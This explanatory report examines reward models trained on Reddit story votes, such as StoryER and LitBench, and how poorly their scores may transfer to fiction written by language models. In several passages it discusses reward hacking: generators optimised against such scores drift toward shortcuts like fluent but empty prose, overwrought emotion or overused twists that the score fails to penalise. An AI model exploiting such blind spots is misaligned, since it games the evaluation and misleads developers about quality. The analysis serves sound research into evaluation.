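# Judging stories by language models with reward models trained on votes for human stories

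## How votes on human stories become a reward model

A reward model takes a text as input and returns a number that represents the text's quality. To build one, developers collect pairs of texts, record which text in each pair people preferred, and adjust a language model until it gives the preferred texts higher scores. For fiction, many human preferences are already recorded online, because readers on story-sharing forums vote for the stories they enjoy. A vote-trained reward model learns from those votes. The votes are for stories written by people, but developers mostly use the model to score stories by language models, and it is far from obvious that the scores are valid for those stories.

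Developers use the scores for ranking, selecting and training. To rank two language models, a developer gives them the same story prompts, scores the results and places the model with the higher scores first, without paying any readers. To select among one model's stories, the developer generates, say, sixteen for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-n selection. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *StoryAlign* with their own reward model. In training, the generator writes a story, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the generator's weights so that high-scoring stories become more likely. After many rounds the generator produces whatever kind of story scores well. The experiments in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) include a story generator trained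 this way with a vote-trained reward model.

### Why fiction has no automatic check

In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running the code against tests. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) point out in *LitBench* that much of the recent progress in both fields came from training on such checks. Fiction can't be checked this way, because one prompt can have many good stories, and two of them may not share a sentence.

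Older automatic measures are of little use for judging stories. BLEU and ROUGE, standard for translation and summaries, count the words a text shares with a reference version, which is a poor guide to a story's quality. Other programs learned to detect incoherence, a common fault of early machine-made stories. *StoryER* (Chen, Vo and colleagues, 2022) tested two of these, UNION and MANPLTS, on pairs of stories by people. They gave the higher score to the story with more votes 48.7% and 53.1% of the time, respectively, where guessing gives 50%. Human writers seldom produce outright incoherent stories, so detecting incoherence does little to tell better ones from worse.

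Expert readers do better, but no one can afford to have them judge text at the scale language models produce it. A learned score is used instead, which assumes that readers agree enough for a model to learn from their judgments. Fein and colleagues support this assumption with psychologist Teresa Amabile's 1982 finding that expert readers largely agree when they rank prose and poetry. This support is indirect, because the readers who vote on a public forum are mostly not experts.

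Most work on the problem uses comparisons between two stories instead of grades. *UniCreative* (2026) gives the usual reasons. A grade such as 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning without something to compare it with, while choosing between two texts is closer to how people judge. Comparing two answers to the same prompt also removes the effect of the prompt, since it is harder to write well for some prompts than for others.

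### The forum and the first vote-trained model

r/WritingPrompts is a forum on the website Reddit. One user posts a premise or an instruction ("Make me cry in two sentences" is one example), other users reply with stories, and readers vote the replies up or down. When Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) released the preprint of *LitBench*, the forum had 18.9 million subscribers and more than a million stories. Several stories usually answer the same prompt, which gives researchers ready-made comparisons.

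Chen and colleagues built the earlier vote-trained model, StoryER, from this forum. They collected 193,842 stories from before March 2020, left out those from the last few months, which had had little time to gather votes, and kept stories of 200 to 800 words. They then paired stories that had at least 50 upvotes with stories that had zero or fewer under the same prompt, which gave 116,971 pairs from 63,929 stories. They trained a model to give each story a score between 0 and 1, with a loss that is zero once the popular story's score is at least 0.3 higher than the other's. The model's pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it prefers the text that people preferred, was 73.9% on prompts outside the training data.

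Two features of this design limit what the 73.9% can show. Each pair sets a highly upvoted story against one that nobody upvoted, but most stories fall between these extremes. The pairing rule also ignores how soon after the prompt each story was posted. Early replies have more time to collect 50 votes, so the labels may partly reflect posting time.

### How LitBench filters the votes

LitBench is a larger and stricter successor that uses stories from the same forum. Fein and colleagues took the training stories from a public collection of r/WritingPrompts posts from before 2023. For the test stories, they searched Reddit, starting from more than 5,000 prompts, and kept only stories posted after 2 January 2023. The date split prevents overlap between training and test stories and makes it less likely that the language models being tested were trained on the test stories. The researchers then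 processed both sets in the same way.

1. Every story needs at least 10 upvotes. With fewer, a couple of passing readers can decide which of two stories comes out ahead.
2. Every story has at least 50 words and at most 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one, so the ceiling is roughly 1,500 words). Fein and colleagues found shorter texts too slight to count as creative fiction.
3. The two stories in a pair must differ by at least 25% in upvotes, measured against the winner's count. If the loser has 10 votes, the winner needs at least 14, because 13 votes would give a gap of only 23%.
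4. The winner must be the later of the two posts. An earlier story has had longer to attract readers, so a story that wins despite a late start did not win through extra exposure.
5. The winners and losers must balance in length. After the first four steps the winner was the longer story in 65.25% of pairs, and a program that always chose the longer story would have looked like a fair judge of fiction. Fein and colleagues sorted the pairs by difference in length into 100 groups and removed pairs until longer and shorter winners were equally common.

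The remaining data consist of a training set of 43,827 pairs, drawn from 50,309 different stories, and a test set of 2,480 pairs, drawn from 3,543 stories. The test stories average 550 words. Many of the losing stories have close to the minimum of 10 upvotes, so a typical comparison is between a modestly liked story and one with more upvotes, sometimes many more.

The label on each pair records only which story won, so a winner with 14 votes against 10 counts as much in training as one with several thousand against 10, although the second result is much stronger evidence of what readers like.

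### From pairs to a score

The main LitBench model starts from a general language model with 8 billion parameters, from the Llama family. Fein and colleagues added a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a story into a single number, and then trained all the weights together. The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised for paired comparisons such as sports results. It converts the difference between two scores into the probability that the first text is preferred:

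P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two stories. The function σ squeezes any difference into the range from 0 to 1, with a difference of zero giving exactly one half. For each training pair the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose one story scores 2 and the other scores 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 1 / 1.368, which is about 0.73, so the model predicts a 73% chance that readers prefer the higher-scoring story. If they did, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If they preferred the other story, the difference in the formula becomes −1, the predicted chance of the actual outcome is 27%, and the loss is about 1.31. The loss is therefore much larger for a confident mistake than for a correct prediction, and training moves the scores furthest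 on the pairs that the model gets most wrong. If the difference is 3 and readers preferred the higher-scoring story, the model already gives that outcome a 95% chance, so the loss can't fall much further.

The formula uses only the difference between two stories' scores. Adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction and every loss unchanged, so a score of 2.3 is uninformative without another score to compare it with. Both stories in a training pair answer the same prompt, so the training never compares a horror story written for one prompt with a comedy written for another. Chen and colleagues warn of the same restriction in their own model, whose scores they call unpredictable for two unrelated stories.

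A Bradley–Terry model still scores each story separately. This is convenient for the uses described above, because a thousand stories need a thousand scores instead of half a million comparisons.

### Models that name a winner

A generative reward model is a language model fine-tuned to read two stories together and name the better one, with or without written reasoning. Fein and colleagues trained two versions. One outputs a single letter, A or B. The other writes a rationale before giving its verdict, and was trained on example rationales written by GPT-4.1, a general model from OpenAI. The researchers shuffled the order of the stories to keep the models from learning to favour whichever came first or second.

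A language-model judge needs no such training, because it is a general language model prompted to compare or score texts. To help the judges, Fein and colleagues wrote several prompts, some with literary criteria such as imagery and tension, others with only a request to predict which story would get more Reddit upvotes. They chose the best prompt for each model family using 500 separate pairs of stories. Since judges tend to favor stories in a certain position, the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

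The table gives the pairwise accuracies that Fein and colleagues report for the 2,480 test pairs.

| System | Training on the votes | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model (Llama, 8 billion parameters) | yes | 78% |
| Generative reward model, verdict only (Qwen, 7 billion) | yes | 78% |
| Generative reward model with written reasoning | yes | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | no | 73.1% |
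| DeepSeek-R1 as judge | no | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | 70.2% |
| Gemma 3 (12 billion) as judge | no | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) as judge | no | 58.1% |

Training on the voted pairs improved the small models a lot. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scores 58.1% as a judge and 78% after training, ahead of much larger commercial models. With 2,480 test pairs, chance alone shifts such a score by somewhat less than two points in either direction. The five-point lead over Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore larger than chance would explain, but the lead that Fein and colleagues report for the Bradley–Terry model over the best generative one is small enough to be chance. The judges were models of 2024 and early 2025, and the table doesn't show how the much stronger models released since then would do.

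Written reasoning made the trained model worse, which surprised the researchers because reasoning usually helps in mathematics and code. They suggest that it adds noise to judgements of narrative quality. The source of the rationales may also matter, since GPT-4.1, which wrote them, agreed with the votes on only 70.2% of the test pairs. Reasoning did less harm in larger models. The reasoning version started lower and climbed steadily to 74% as model size increased, while the verdict-only version hardly changed.

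When a model is trained to reason about preferences between two options, it can write a worthless critique and still pick the right option half the time, so rewarding only correct verdicts also rewards bad critiques. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this by also scoring the critique against key points that another model has learned to extract from human critiques. Their best model reached 69.6% on the LitBench pairs, up from 67.0% before training. Six publicly available reward models, which other groups had trained for general use, scored between 57.4% and 69.8%. The LitBench pairs were only one of many sources of training data for *EnGRICH*, and none of these results comes near 78%. Knowing what people prefer in chatbot answers seems to help only partly in predicting which story a forum will vote for.

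### What the filters contribute

Fein and colleagues also tested whether their filtering was worth the loss of training data. They trained Bradley–Terry models with 1 billion parameters on two less strictly filtered versions of the training data, one with 395,000 pairs and one with 1.03 million, compared with 43,827 pairs in the final version. They then evaluated all the models on the same filtered test set.

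Without the rule on posting times, accuracy levelled off at 65%, however much training data was used. With rules on posting times and vote gaps but no balancing of length, it levelled off at 70%, and the model strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs. The model trained on the filtered pairs did better than both. The other two had roughly ten to twenty times as many training pairs, but their labels partly reflected earlier posting or greater length.

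The second failure is an example of a shortcut, a surface feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what makes a story good. Length was easy to find and remove because anyone can count words. Fein and colleagues could balance length only because they had thought of it, and balancing does nothing about a feature that no one has looked for.

These ablations are limited evidence for the filters, because the test set went through the same filters as the full training set. They show that the filters matter a great deal for predicting filtered votes, but not that filtered votes reflect good writing more closely. The main argument for that second claim is that each filtering step is plausible. For example, few people would consider posting time part of a story's literary quality.

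### What 78% covers

The headline accuracy of about 78% applies to a narrow set of comparisons. The trained model gave the higher score to the more popular story in some 1,930 of 2,480 test pairs. Both stories in a pair were posted by users on r/WritingPrompts under the same prompt, from 2023 onwards. Each had at least 10 upvotes, their upvote counts differed by at least a quarter, and the more popular story was posted later. Story length was balanced over the whole set.

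How good 78% is depends on how predictable the votes are. Votes also respond to humour, timing and an author's reputation, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the 550 misses may be pairs where the weaker story got more votes. No one has measured how often a second crowd of readers would reproduce the first crowd's ranking, so it is unclear whether 78% is close to the best possible or well short of it.

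The test excludes stories with fewer than 10 votes, and it excludes closely matched stories because the filter removes pairs with a small vote gap. Accuracy also counts a pair as correct whether the winner leads by 3 points or by 0.01, so it does not measure whether the predicted probabilities are right, such as whether stories given a 73% chance of winning do win 73% of the time. High accuracy on pairs also does not guarantee that the score will find the best of sixty stories, because a single badly inflated score can make the wrong story win.

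The test is also confined to one community. Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, according to reports that Fein and colleagues cite. When Chen and colleagues ran StoryER on fiction from outside the forum, its average score was 0.23 for fairy tales, 0.32 for a collection of children's books and 0.29 for a general collection of books, all lower than the 0.35 average for the forum's own low-voted amateur stories. They concluded that a different style of writing misleads the model, and they list this problem first among their limitations.

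This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Using the model on stories by language models is another. Fein and colleagues treat all their stories as written by people, but none of the filters checks this. The test stories date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so a few may have been written with AI help. Still, the 78% is essentially a result about human writing. This report uses "transfer" to mean how well a reward model's accuracy on human-written stories holds for stories written by language models. Measuring transfer takes separate experiments, and Fein and colleagues ran a small number of them.

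Chen and colleagues found an early indication that StoryER scores match readers' ratings less closely for machine stories than for human ones. They asked eight readers per story to rate 200 stories from the forum and 200 from language models that they had trained on the same forum. The rank correlation between the readers' ratings and the StoryER scores, which is 1 when the two orders match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.58 for the human stories and 0.34 for the machine ones. The machine stories came from small models of 2022, and the researchers had excluded severely incoherent stories, so the size of the drop may not hold for current generators.

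## What changes when a language model wrote the story

When a developer uses a vote-trained reward model to judge stories by a language model, up to three things change at once. The texts differ from the human stories the reward model was trained on, the features that marked a better story on the forum may no longer do so, and the developer may want to please people other than the forum's voters. All three changes are called distribution shift, but they cause different errors. The invented prompt "A dragon applies for a job at a bank" helps to separate them.

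### Three kinds of shift

The first change is in the stories being compared. Suppose four forum users answer the prompt. One writes the interview as a transcript, one writes a tragedy about a lost hoard, one writes a heist, and one gives up after a good opening joke. A language model given the prompt four times might return four polished stories in which the dragon squeezes through the door and the manager learns to trust it. The reward model was trained on choices like the one between the transcript and the tragedy, but not on choices among four versions of the same plot. Even if the voters' taste applied fully to these new stories, the reward model has only an estimate of that taste, and the estimate is least reliable where it had no examples. In *POLARIS*, a method for training a small model to write long stories, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) give a related reason for avoiding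 trained reward models, which is that they can go stale as the generator's stories drift away from the data they learned from.

The link between a feature and quality can also change while the readers stay the same. In one forum story, the dragon stops mid-interview to admit that it is lonely. The competing stories have no such moment, so readers take it as a sign that the writer thought about the character. If a language model puts a lonely pause into every story, the same readers will soon tire of it. Rajendhran and colleagues ran into this kind of problem. Their scoring rubric rewarded qualities such as emotional richness and fully realised scenes, but models optimised for those qualities wrote overwrought prose, so the team had to add a penalty for it.

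Finally, the judges can change while the text stays the same. Say the dragon story ends on a pun about liquid assets. A forum reader who wants a laugh votes it up, and a magazine editor rejects it because the characters exist only to set up the pun. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) studied such differences in five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. In one dataset, lay readers preferred the machine's text to the human's 57.6% of the time. In two others, critics and other literary professionals preferred it 13.1% and 2.2% of the time.

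The judges alone can't explain those percentages, because the texts differed too. The lay readers compared film synopses by a small language model with synopses by average writers. The professionals compared GPT-4 with the novelist Patricio Pron, or chatbots of 2023 with stories from *The New Yorker*. Marco and colleagues learned more by training a small model for each reader to predict that reader's preferences from 17 measurable features of the texts, then grouping the readers by which features mattered most. Although the procedure had no information about expertise, it put most lay readers in one group and most experts in the other. Sentence length, depth of clauses, vocabulary and readability mattered more to the lay group, while variety of topic, sentence rhythm and changes of feeling mattered more to the expert group. In the human stories that experts favoured, neighbouring sentences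 were also less closely linked in meaning, so a score that rewards smooth transitions could favour the stories experts like less.

Experiments on transfer often change the texts and the judges at the same time. When Fein and colleagues tested their reward model on stories by GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the judges were 46 paid crowd-workers in the United States and Britain instead of Reddit voters. If the model agreed with the workers less often than with the votes, the cause could be the machine stories, the new readers or both. The drop that Chen and colleagues found when StoryER scored machine stories is easier to interpret, because recruited readers rated both the human and the machine stories.

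### What the votes reward

Which features might lose their meaning depends on which ones the votes favoured. Fein and colleagues represented each story as an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its content. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to describe the difference between the winner and the loser of each pair using a few of 32 features. A language model named the features from examples, and a linear classifier learned how strongly each one predicted the winner.

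The table shows the features they list and the classifier's coefficient for each. A positive coefficient means the feature favours a story, and prevalence is the share of pairs in which the feature was active.

| Feature | Coefficient | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist's detailed inner thoughts and self-reflection | +0.178 | 27.0% |
| Self-referential storytelling, such as breaking the fourth wall | +0.157 | 10.9% |
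| Dialogue with wit, irony or dark humour | +0.139 | 12.1% |
| Warm depictions of close family | +0.107 | 26.4% |
| Reflection on the personal impact of strange events | +0.086 | 9.4% |
| First-person narration that stays on the narrator | −0.288 | 27.4% |
| Extended world-building or lore | −0.084 | 10.7% |
| Dialogue-heavy exposition with little narrative around it | −0.074 | 11.3% |
| Abrupt shift from despair to hope | −0.073 | 5.1% |
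| Vivid pain, illness or death | −0.054 | 4.3% |

Introspection has the largest positive coefficient and sustained first-person narration the largest negative one. The two often go together, but each coefficient in a linear classifier measures the effect of one feature with the others held fixed. Voters may have liked knowing what a character was thinking but disliked a self-absorbed narrator. Witty dialogue has a positive coefficient, and dialogue that only delivers information has a negative one.

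With these features alone, the classifier picked the winner in 61.2% of held-out pairs. That is 11 points above guessing, compared with 28 points for the full reward model, so the 32 features miss most of what the full model has learned. The result supports only the claim that some of the signal in the votes comes from recognisable literary qualities, though Fein and colleagues conclude more strongly that the votes reflect these qualities and not just popularity. The feature names are also a language model's guesses about what the examples had in common.

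The researchers also annotated 50 pairs. Winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, such as a tyrant queen who overcame her opponents with absurd politeness. Many losing stories felt dry and unemotional, and some were hard to finish because the plot was confusing, the wording was odd or too many characters appeared in a short space.

Knowing that a story has a certain feature can be little help in judging it. For one pair in the dataset, the prompt asked for a story of at most 50 words with a twist ending. In the winning story, a singer steps through velvet curtains, performs to thunderous applause, and then reaches for the shampoo, because she is in the shower. The losing story recounts the wars of God and Satan until Satan wins for good and smears God's blood on the walls of an asylum. Both stories have a twist, so the presence of one can't explain the votes, and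 readers apparently preferred the first twist to the second.

### How model-written fiction differs from human fiction

Early comparisons mostly measured how much worse stories by language models were than human stories. Xia and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which stories by language models were three to ten times less likely to pass expert evaluation than stories by professional authors. More recent studies have examined how the stories differ and found that many of the differences are in structure.

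For *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) took 10,272 stories from published anthologies and had a language model work out a writing prompt for each. They gave the prompts to five models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The stories averaged about 4,750 words. Another language model then answered 304 questions about each story, on topics such as plot, time and perspective. Its answers agreed well with those of human checkers on a sample of 240 items (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The table gives some of the averages, with the five models combined.

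| Measure | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's own choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Protagonist's conduct is morally ambivalent | 59% | 38% |
| Emotion appears mainly as bodily sensation or metaphor | 38% | 81% |
| Jumps in time (scale of 1 to 5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Depth of access to inner life (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.93 |
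| Share of dialogue (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 2.70 |
| Breaking the fourth wall (average code, higher is more) | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Direct address to the reader (average code, higher is more) | 0.28 | 0.07 |

Stories by language models are tidier and contain more explanation than human stories. A classifier that used only narrative features, not style, could tell the two apart with an F1 score of 93.2 out of 100. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Russell and colleagues then had Gemini rewrite 278 of its own stories to remove clichés, purple prose and similar faults. The classifier's score on these stories fell only from 95.5 to 93.9, so polishing the sentences did little to make their structure more like that of human stories.

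Machine-written characters also tend to have tidier arcs. *CASPER in the Machine* (Brei, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared 200 stories from the forum r/shortstories with 4,400 by eight small or older models. A language model answered eight either-or questions about each protagonist, such as whether the character changes and whether the story settles the character's fate. Most machine stories settled the protagonist's fate, while most human stories left it open. Machine protagonists were also more likely to change. These labels are rough, since the experts who checked the method agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.56).

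Some of the differences seem to come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used OLMo, a 32-billion-parameter open model whose intermediate versions are public. They cut off human stories partway, had four successive versions write the rest, and compared the results with the original endings. For stories from *The New Yorker*, sentences expressing conflict made up about 20% of the human endings and 7.5% of the final version's. Emotionally neutral sentences made up 29% of the human endings and 45% of the final version's. The model also moved between topics in more even steps than the human authors, and its style varied about half as much from story to story.

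When the model continued stories from *The New Yorker*, the share of sentences that expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity fell by about 21 percentage points, but it fell by only 6 for stories from a public website that anyone can post to. *StoryScope* also used published fiction as its human standard. Stories on r/WritingPrompts are closer to those on the public website, so the texts a reward model trained on votes has to score may change less than the *StoryScope* figures suggest. Li, Zhu and colleagues did not ask readers whether the flatter endings were worse, so their results show that the texts differ but not how much the difference matters to readers.

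Language models also vary individual phrases less than human writers do. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts four-word sequences, and the counts indicate that models continue any given three words in fewer ways.

### Features that every candidate shares

When a developer chooses between several stories by one language model, the differences among those stories matter more than their average difference from human fiction. A feature that predicts votes well on the forum can be useless here if every story has it. The table below is an invented example with four drafts by one model for the dragon prompt. It treats three LitBench features as present or absent and adds up their coefficients to make a score. The last column is the average grade readers would give.

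| Draft | Inner thoughts (+0.178) | Self-reference (+0.157) | Witty dialogue (+0.139) | Score | Readers' grade out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no | 0.178 | 8 |
| B | yes | no | no | 0.178 | 5 |
| C | yes | no | yes | 0.317 | 6 |
| D | yes | no | no | 0.178 | 3 |

All four drafts include the character's thoughts, so each gets the same 0.178 for introspection, which cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Self-reference also cancels, because no draft has it. Only witty dialogue still affects the ranking, and it puts C first. The Bradley–Terry formula gives draft A a 50% chance of beating draft D, although readers think A is far better. On the forum, some stories have introspection and others don't, so the same coefficient would have helped to separate them.

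The real reward model uses far more than three features, and it can respond to both the amount and the quality of a draft's introspection. But a feature that is nearly the same in every draft still does little to help it rank them, so the ranking may depend on weaker or accidental cues.

The published figures suggest that a single model's stories are nearly alike in introspection and self-reference. Brei and colleagues found that the inner lives of machine protagonists were overwhelmingly clear to the reader. Most of the human protagonists in their comparison were just as transparent, so an either-or label misses some of the variation that LitBench found. The *StoryScope* models also went deeper into their characters' inner lives than the human authors did. Self-reference varies little because it is so rare. The model stories had an average code of 0.07 for addressing the reader, on a scale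 where "never" counts as zero, which means that at least 93% of them never do it.

Witty dialogue and first-person focus are more likely to vary, but the evidence is thinner. *StoryScope* measures how much dialogue a story has, not how witty the dialogue is, and its table gives averages across five models rather than the spread within one. World-building and family warmth probably depend a good deal on the prompt, which is the same for every candidate. Whether the protagonist's story is settled at the end clearly does vary. In Brei and colleagues' generated stories, the answer was the same every time for only 3% of prompts. That figure must pool stories from several models, because three independent drafts with two possible answers would agree at least a quarter of the time by chance. However, settled endings are not among the listed LitBench features.

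*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared whole stories written for 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts by forum users and by ten language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. An automatic method judged which of two candidate stories had a narrative closer to that of a reference story, and it agreed with human annotators in 82% of a sample of 100 comparisons. For most models, when the reference and one candidate were by the same model for the same prompt, that candidate was judged closer 80% to 90% of the time. When the reference and one candidate were by humans, the human candidate was judged closer only 30.8% of the time. Raising the randomness of generation or telling the model what to avoid did little to make its stories more varied.

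Li, Zhu and colleagues had OLMo continue each opening five times. In the last two versions of OLMo, the five continuations varied in style only 37% to 43% as much as the raw model's. A developer who generates several candidates and keeps one is in a similar situation. The reward model learned from votes to choose between stories by different people, but here it has to choose between close variations by one model.

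### Fluency as a possible shortcut

Fluency, meaning smooth, grammatical sentences that are easy to read, might be a feature of this kind. Amateur writers vary in fluency, and the more fluent ones may also tend to build better plots. Fluency would then predict votes on the forum, and a reward model could come to rely on it as a shortcut. But current language models nearly always write fluently, so the shortcut would score all their stories about equally high, even the ones with no substance, and would not help find the best. It might also rank machine stories above less polished human ones.

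Some of this argument has support. In a 2023 comparison that Marco and colleagues reanalysed, the best commercial models matched or surpassed writing students in fluency and coherence, but the students were still better at creativity and subtle humour. Xia and colleagues tested reward models and language-model judges on sets of four stories. They grouped the sets by the quality that best separated the preferred story from the other three. Nine of the 13 existing systems did better than their own average on the sets where that quality was fluency, and Xia and colleagues conclude that reward models tend to favour fluent stories. But the two models that they trained on story preferences did slightly or clearly worse than their own averages on the same sets. The tendency may therefore be stronger in general-purpose reward models than in those trained on stories.

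The same benchmark is some evidence against the claim that fluency hardly varies among current models. Fluency was the deciding quality in 225 of its 1,133 sets, and language models from 2024 and 2025 wrote most of the stories. However, the sorting method assigns a set to the quality with the largest gap in scores, even if that gap is small, and language models supplied the scores. Each set also included stories from several generators, so the result may not tell us much about drafts from one model. Still, fluency apparently differed at least slightly across those stories.

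LitBench itself provides the main reason for doubt. In the 50 pairs they read, Fein and colleagues found grammatical errors and incoherence in some losing stories, but these faults did not generally distinguish the losers from the winners. If so, training on the votes would have done little to teach the reward model to prefer correct prose. LitBench's minimum of 10 upvotes may explain this, since the clumsiest stories probably never reached it. A reward model trained on StoryER could more plausibly have learned to use correct prose as a shortcut, because the losing stories there had zero upvotes or fewer.

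Reading 50 pairs doesn't settle the question. Fein and colleagues give no counts, and they mention strange wording and confusing plots among the losing stories, which a broader definition of fluency would include. Their observation is also about the stories, not the reward model, which can learn a weak pattern from 43,827 pairs that a person would miss in 50. A more direct test would be to correct the grammar and smooth the sentences of a forum story without changing its plot, and measure how much its score rises.

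## Why machine clichés go unpunished

Language models write fluently, but they also share bad habits. A model may, for example, name one heroine after another Elara and repeatedly put her in a lighthouse. A reward model trained on votes for human stories is unlikely to lower the score for these habits, because they hardly ever appear in the stories people voted on. It also scores each story separately, so it can't detect choices that are repeated across stories.

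### Defining and counting machine clichés

A machine cliché is a phrase, name, image or plot move that language models use far more often than human writers do. This definition uses frequency because people disagree about taste. *SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) cites a study in which people labelled texts as "slop", the popular word for stale machine writing, or not. Agreement between pairs of labellers ranged from a kappa of −0.15, slightly worse than chance, to 0.29. It is easier to agree on how often a pattern appears, but its frequency doesn't show that it is bad in any one story. Elara is a good name, and someone who reads a single machine story may find it fresh.

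Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked each of four models for 5,000 stories, using requests as bare as "Write a story". The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, and 56% of Claude's stories had the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The researchers also counted the 11 words in 272,600 human stories from r/WritingPrompts. The table shows the five most common words, and the last column divides the first share by the second.

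| Word | Share of model stories | Share of forum stories | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 51.2% | 0.086% | about 590 |
| keeper | 48.1% | 0.28% | about 170 |
| Elias | 26.5% | 0.018% | about 1,400 |
| Mara | 16.7% | 0.040% | about 410 |
| Elara | 13.1% | 0.001% | about 12,000 |

The ratio for Elara is very rough because it depends on only three forum stories. The comparison also exaggerates the gap, because the forum's writers were answering specific prompts while the models could write about anything. Hamilton and Mimno report similar behaviour with more complex prompts but give no figures.

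*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) found that names were still highly concentrated when the prompts were more detailed. In the study, 20 models wrote 44,782 stories in four languages, and each story had to include five pictograms in a set order. On average, a model gave its most common name to between 21% and 23% of its named characters, whether or not the prompt told it to avoid clichéd names. In the French stories, 16.6% of the characters were called Leo, a name that accounts for 0.7% of births.

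Some clichés are specific to particular models. In the stories Hamilton and Mimno studied, the name Mara appeared 10,718 times per million words in GPT-5.4-Mini's output and 0.5 times in Gemini's, where the most common name was Elias. Lighthouses were common in the stories of all four models.

Roongta and colleagues counted fixed constructions in 19,928 emails, essays, social posts and chat messages by 18 models. "Delve" and "tapestry", once notorious signs of machine writing, were no more common in the typical model's output than in human writing. Although the sample was not fiction, this shows how quickly a list of clichés can go out of date. Em dashes were much more common in the models' writing, averaging 1.5 to 16.5 per 1,000 words depending on the model, against at most 0.041 in four collections of human writing from before ChatGPT. They warn that the age of those collections and people's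 typing habits may explain part of this gap.

The gap is much narrower for endings. In *StoryScope*, the protagonist's own choice resolved the plot more often in model stories than in human ones, but human writers use such endings often enough that readers have had many chances to react to them.

### When no training pair teaches a penalty

If LitBench's 50,309 training stories use these words as often as the forum stories that Hamilton and Mimno counted, about 43 of them would mention a lighthouse, about nine would include the name Elias, and probably one or none would include Elara.

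A simplified reward model shows why this matters. Let each story have features f₁, f₂ and so on, equal to 1 if the story has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let the score be a weighted sum:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

With the Bradley–Terry loss, one training pair changes the weight w_j by an amount proportional to

(1 − p) × (f_j of the preferred story − f_j of the other story)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the readers' actual choice. If neither story has an Elara, the second bracket is zero and the weight for that name doesn't move. It doesn't move if both stories have one either. After 43,827 pairs, almost none of which contain the name, the weight is still about where it started.

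Lighthouses would appear in enough pairs to change the weight the reward model gives them, but probably in both directions. Forum readers had no obvious reason to vote against a lighthouse, which in a human story is just a setting. Even if they disliked lighthouses slightly, the model could hardly learn this from so few examples. In 43 independent comparisons between equally good stories, chance alone could give the lighthouse stories from about 35% to 65% of the wins.

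A real reward model has billions of weights, but not a separate one for each name. It scores an unfamiliar pattern through internal features that it also uses for other texts, so the score depends on what the pattern resembles. One of the Gemini stories that Hamilton and Mimno collected describes Elias as a man made of "salt, solitude, and the rhythmic ticking of gears". The cliché will raise the score if the reward model represents this passage much like the introspective stories that voters liked, and lower it if the representation is closer to that of the stories with too much invented lore. Nothing in the training data would make the score reflect how tired readers are of Elias.

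The argument is strongest for names and settings, where the ratios are in the hundreds or thousands. It is weaker for tidy endings, which are common in human fiction and probably appeared in thousands of the voted stories.

### Scoring one story at a time

More training data would not fix the other problem, which is that repetition can be seen only by comparing many stories. In a footnote, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* gives the example of chatbot replies that begin with "Okay". One is harmless, but it is a fault if most replies begin that way.

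Suppose, for example, that the reward model adds 0.5 to the score of any story that ends by revealing that the narrator has been dead all along. Readers enjoy the twist when it is rare and tire of it as it spreads. Let q be the share of the stories they read that use the twist, and let its value to them be 0.5 − 1.5q, on the same scale as the score.

| Share of stories with the twist | Added to the score | Worth to readers | Error |
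|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.50 | +0.47 | 0.03 |
| 10% | +0.50 | +0.35 | 0.15 |
| one third | +0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 60% | +0.50 | −0.40 | 0.90 |

The score is almost exactly right at 2% but has the wrong sign at 60%, even though no individual story needs to have changed.

The error can change which story wins. Suppose draft A has the twist and would be worth 1.0 without it, while draft B has no twist and is worth 1.3. The reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 1.3, so it predicts a 55% chance that readers will prefer A. When 2% of stories have the twist, A is worth 1.47 to readers and the true chance is 54%. When 60% have it, A is worth only 0.6 and the true chance falls to 33%, but the reward model still predicts 55%.

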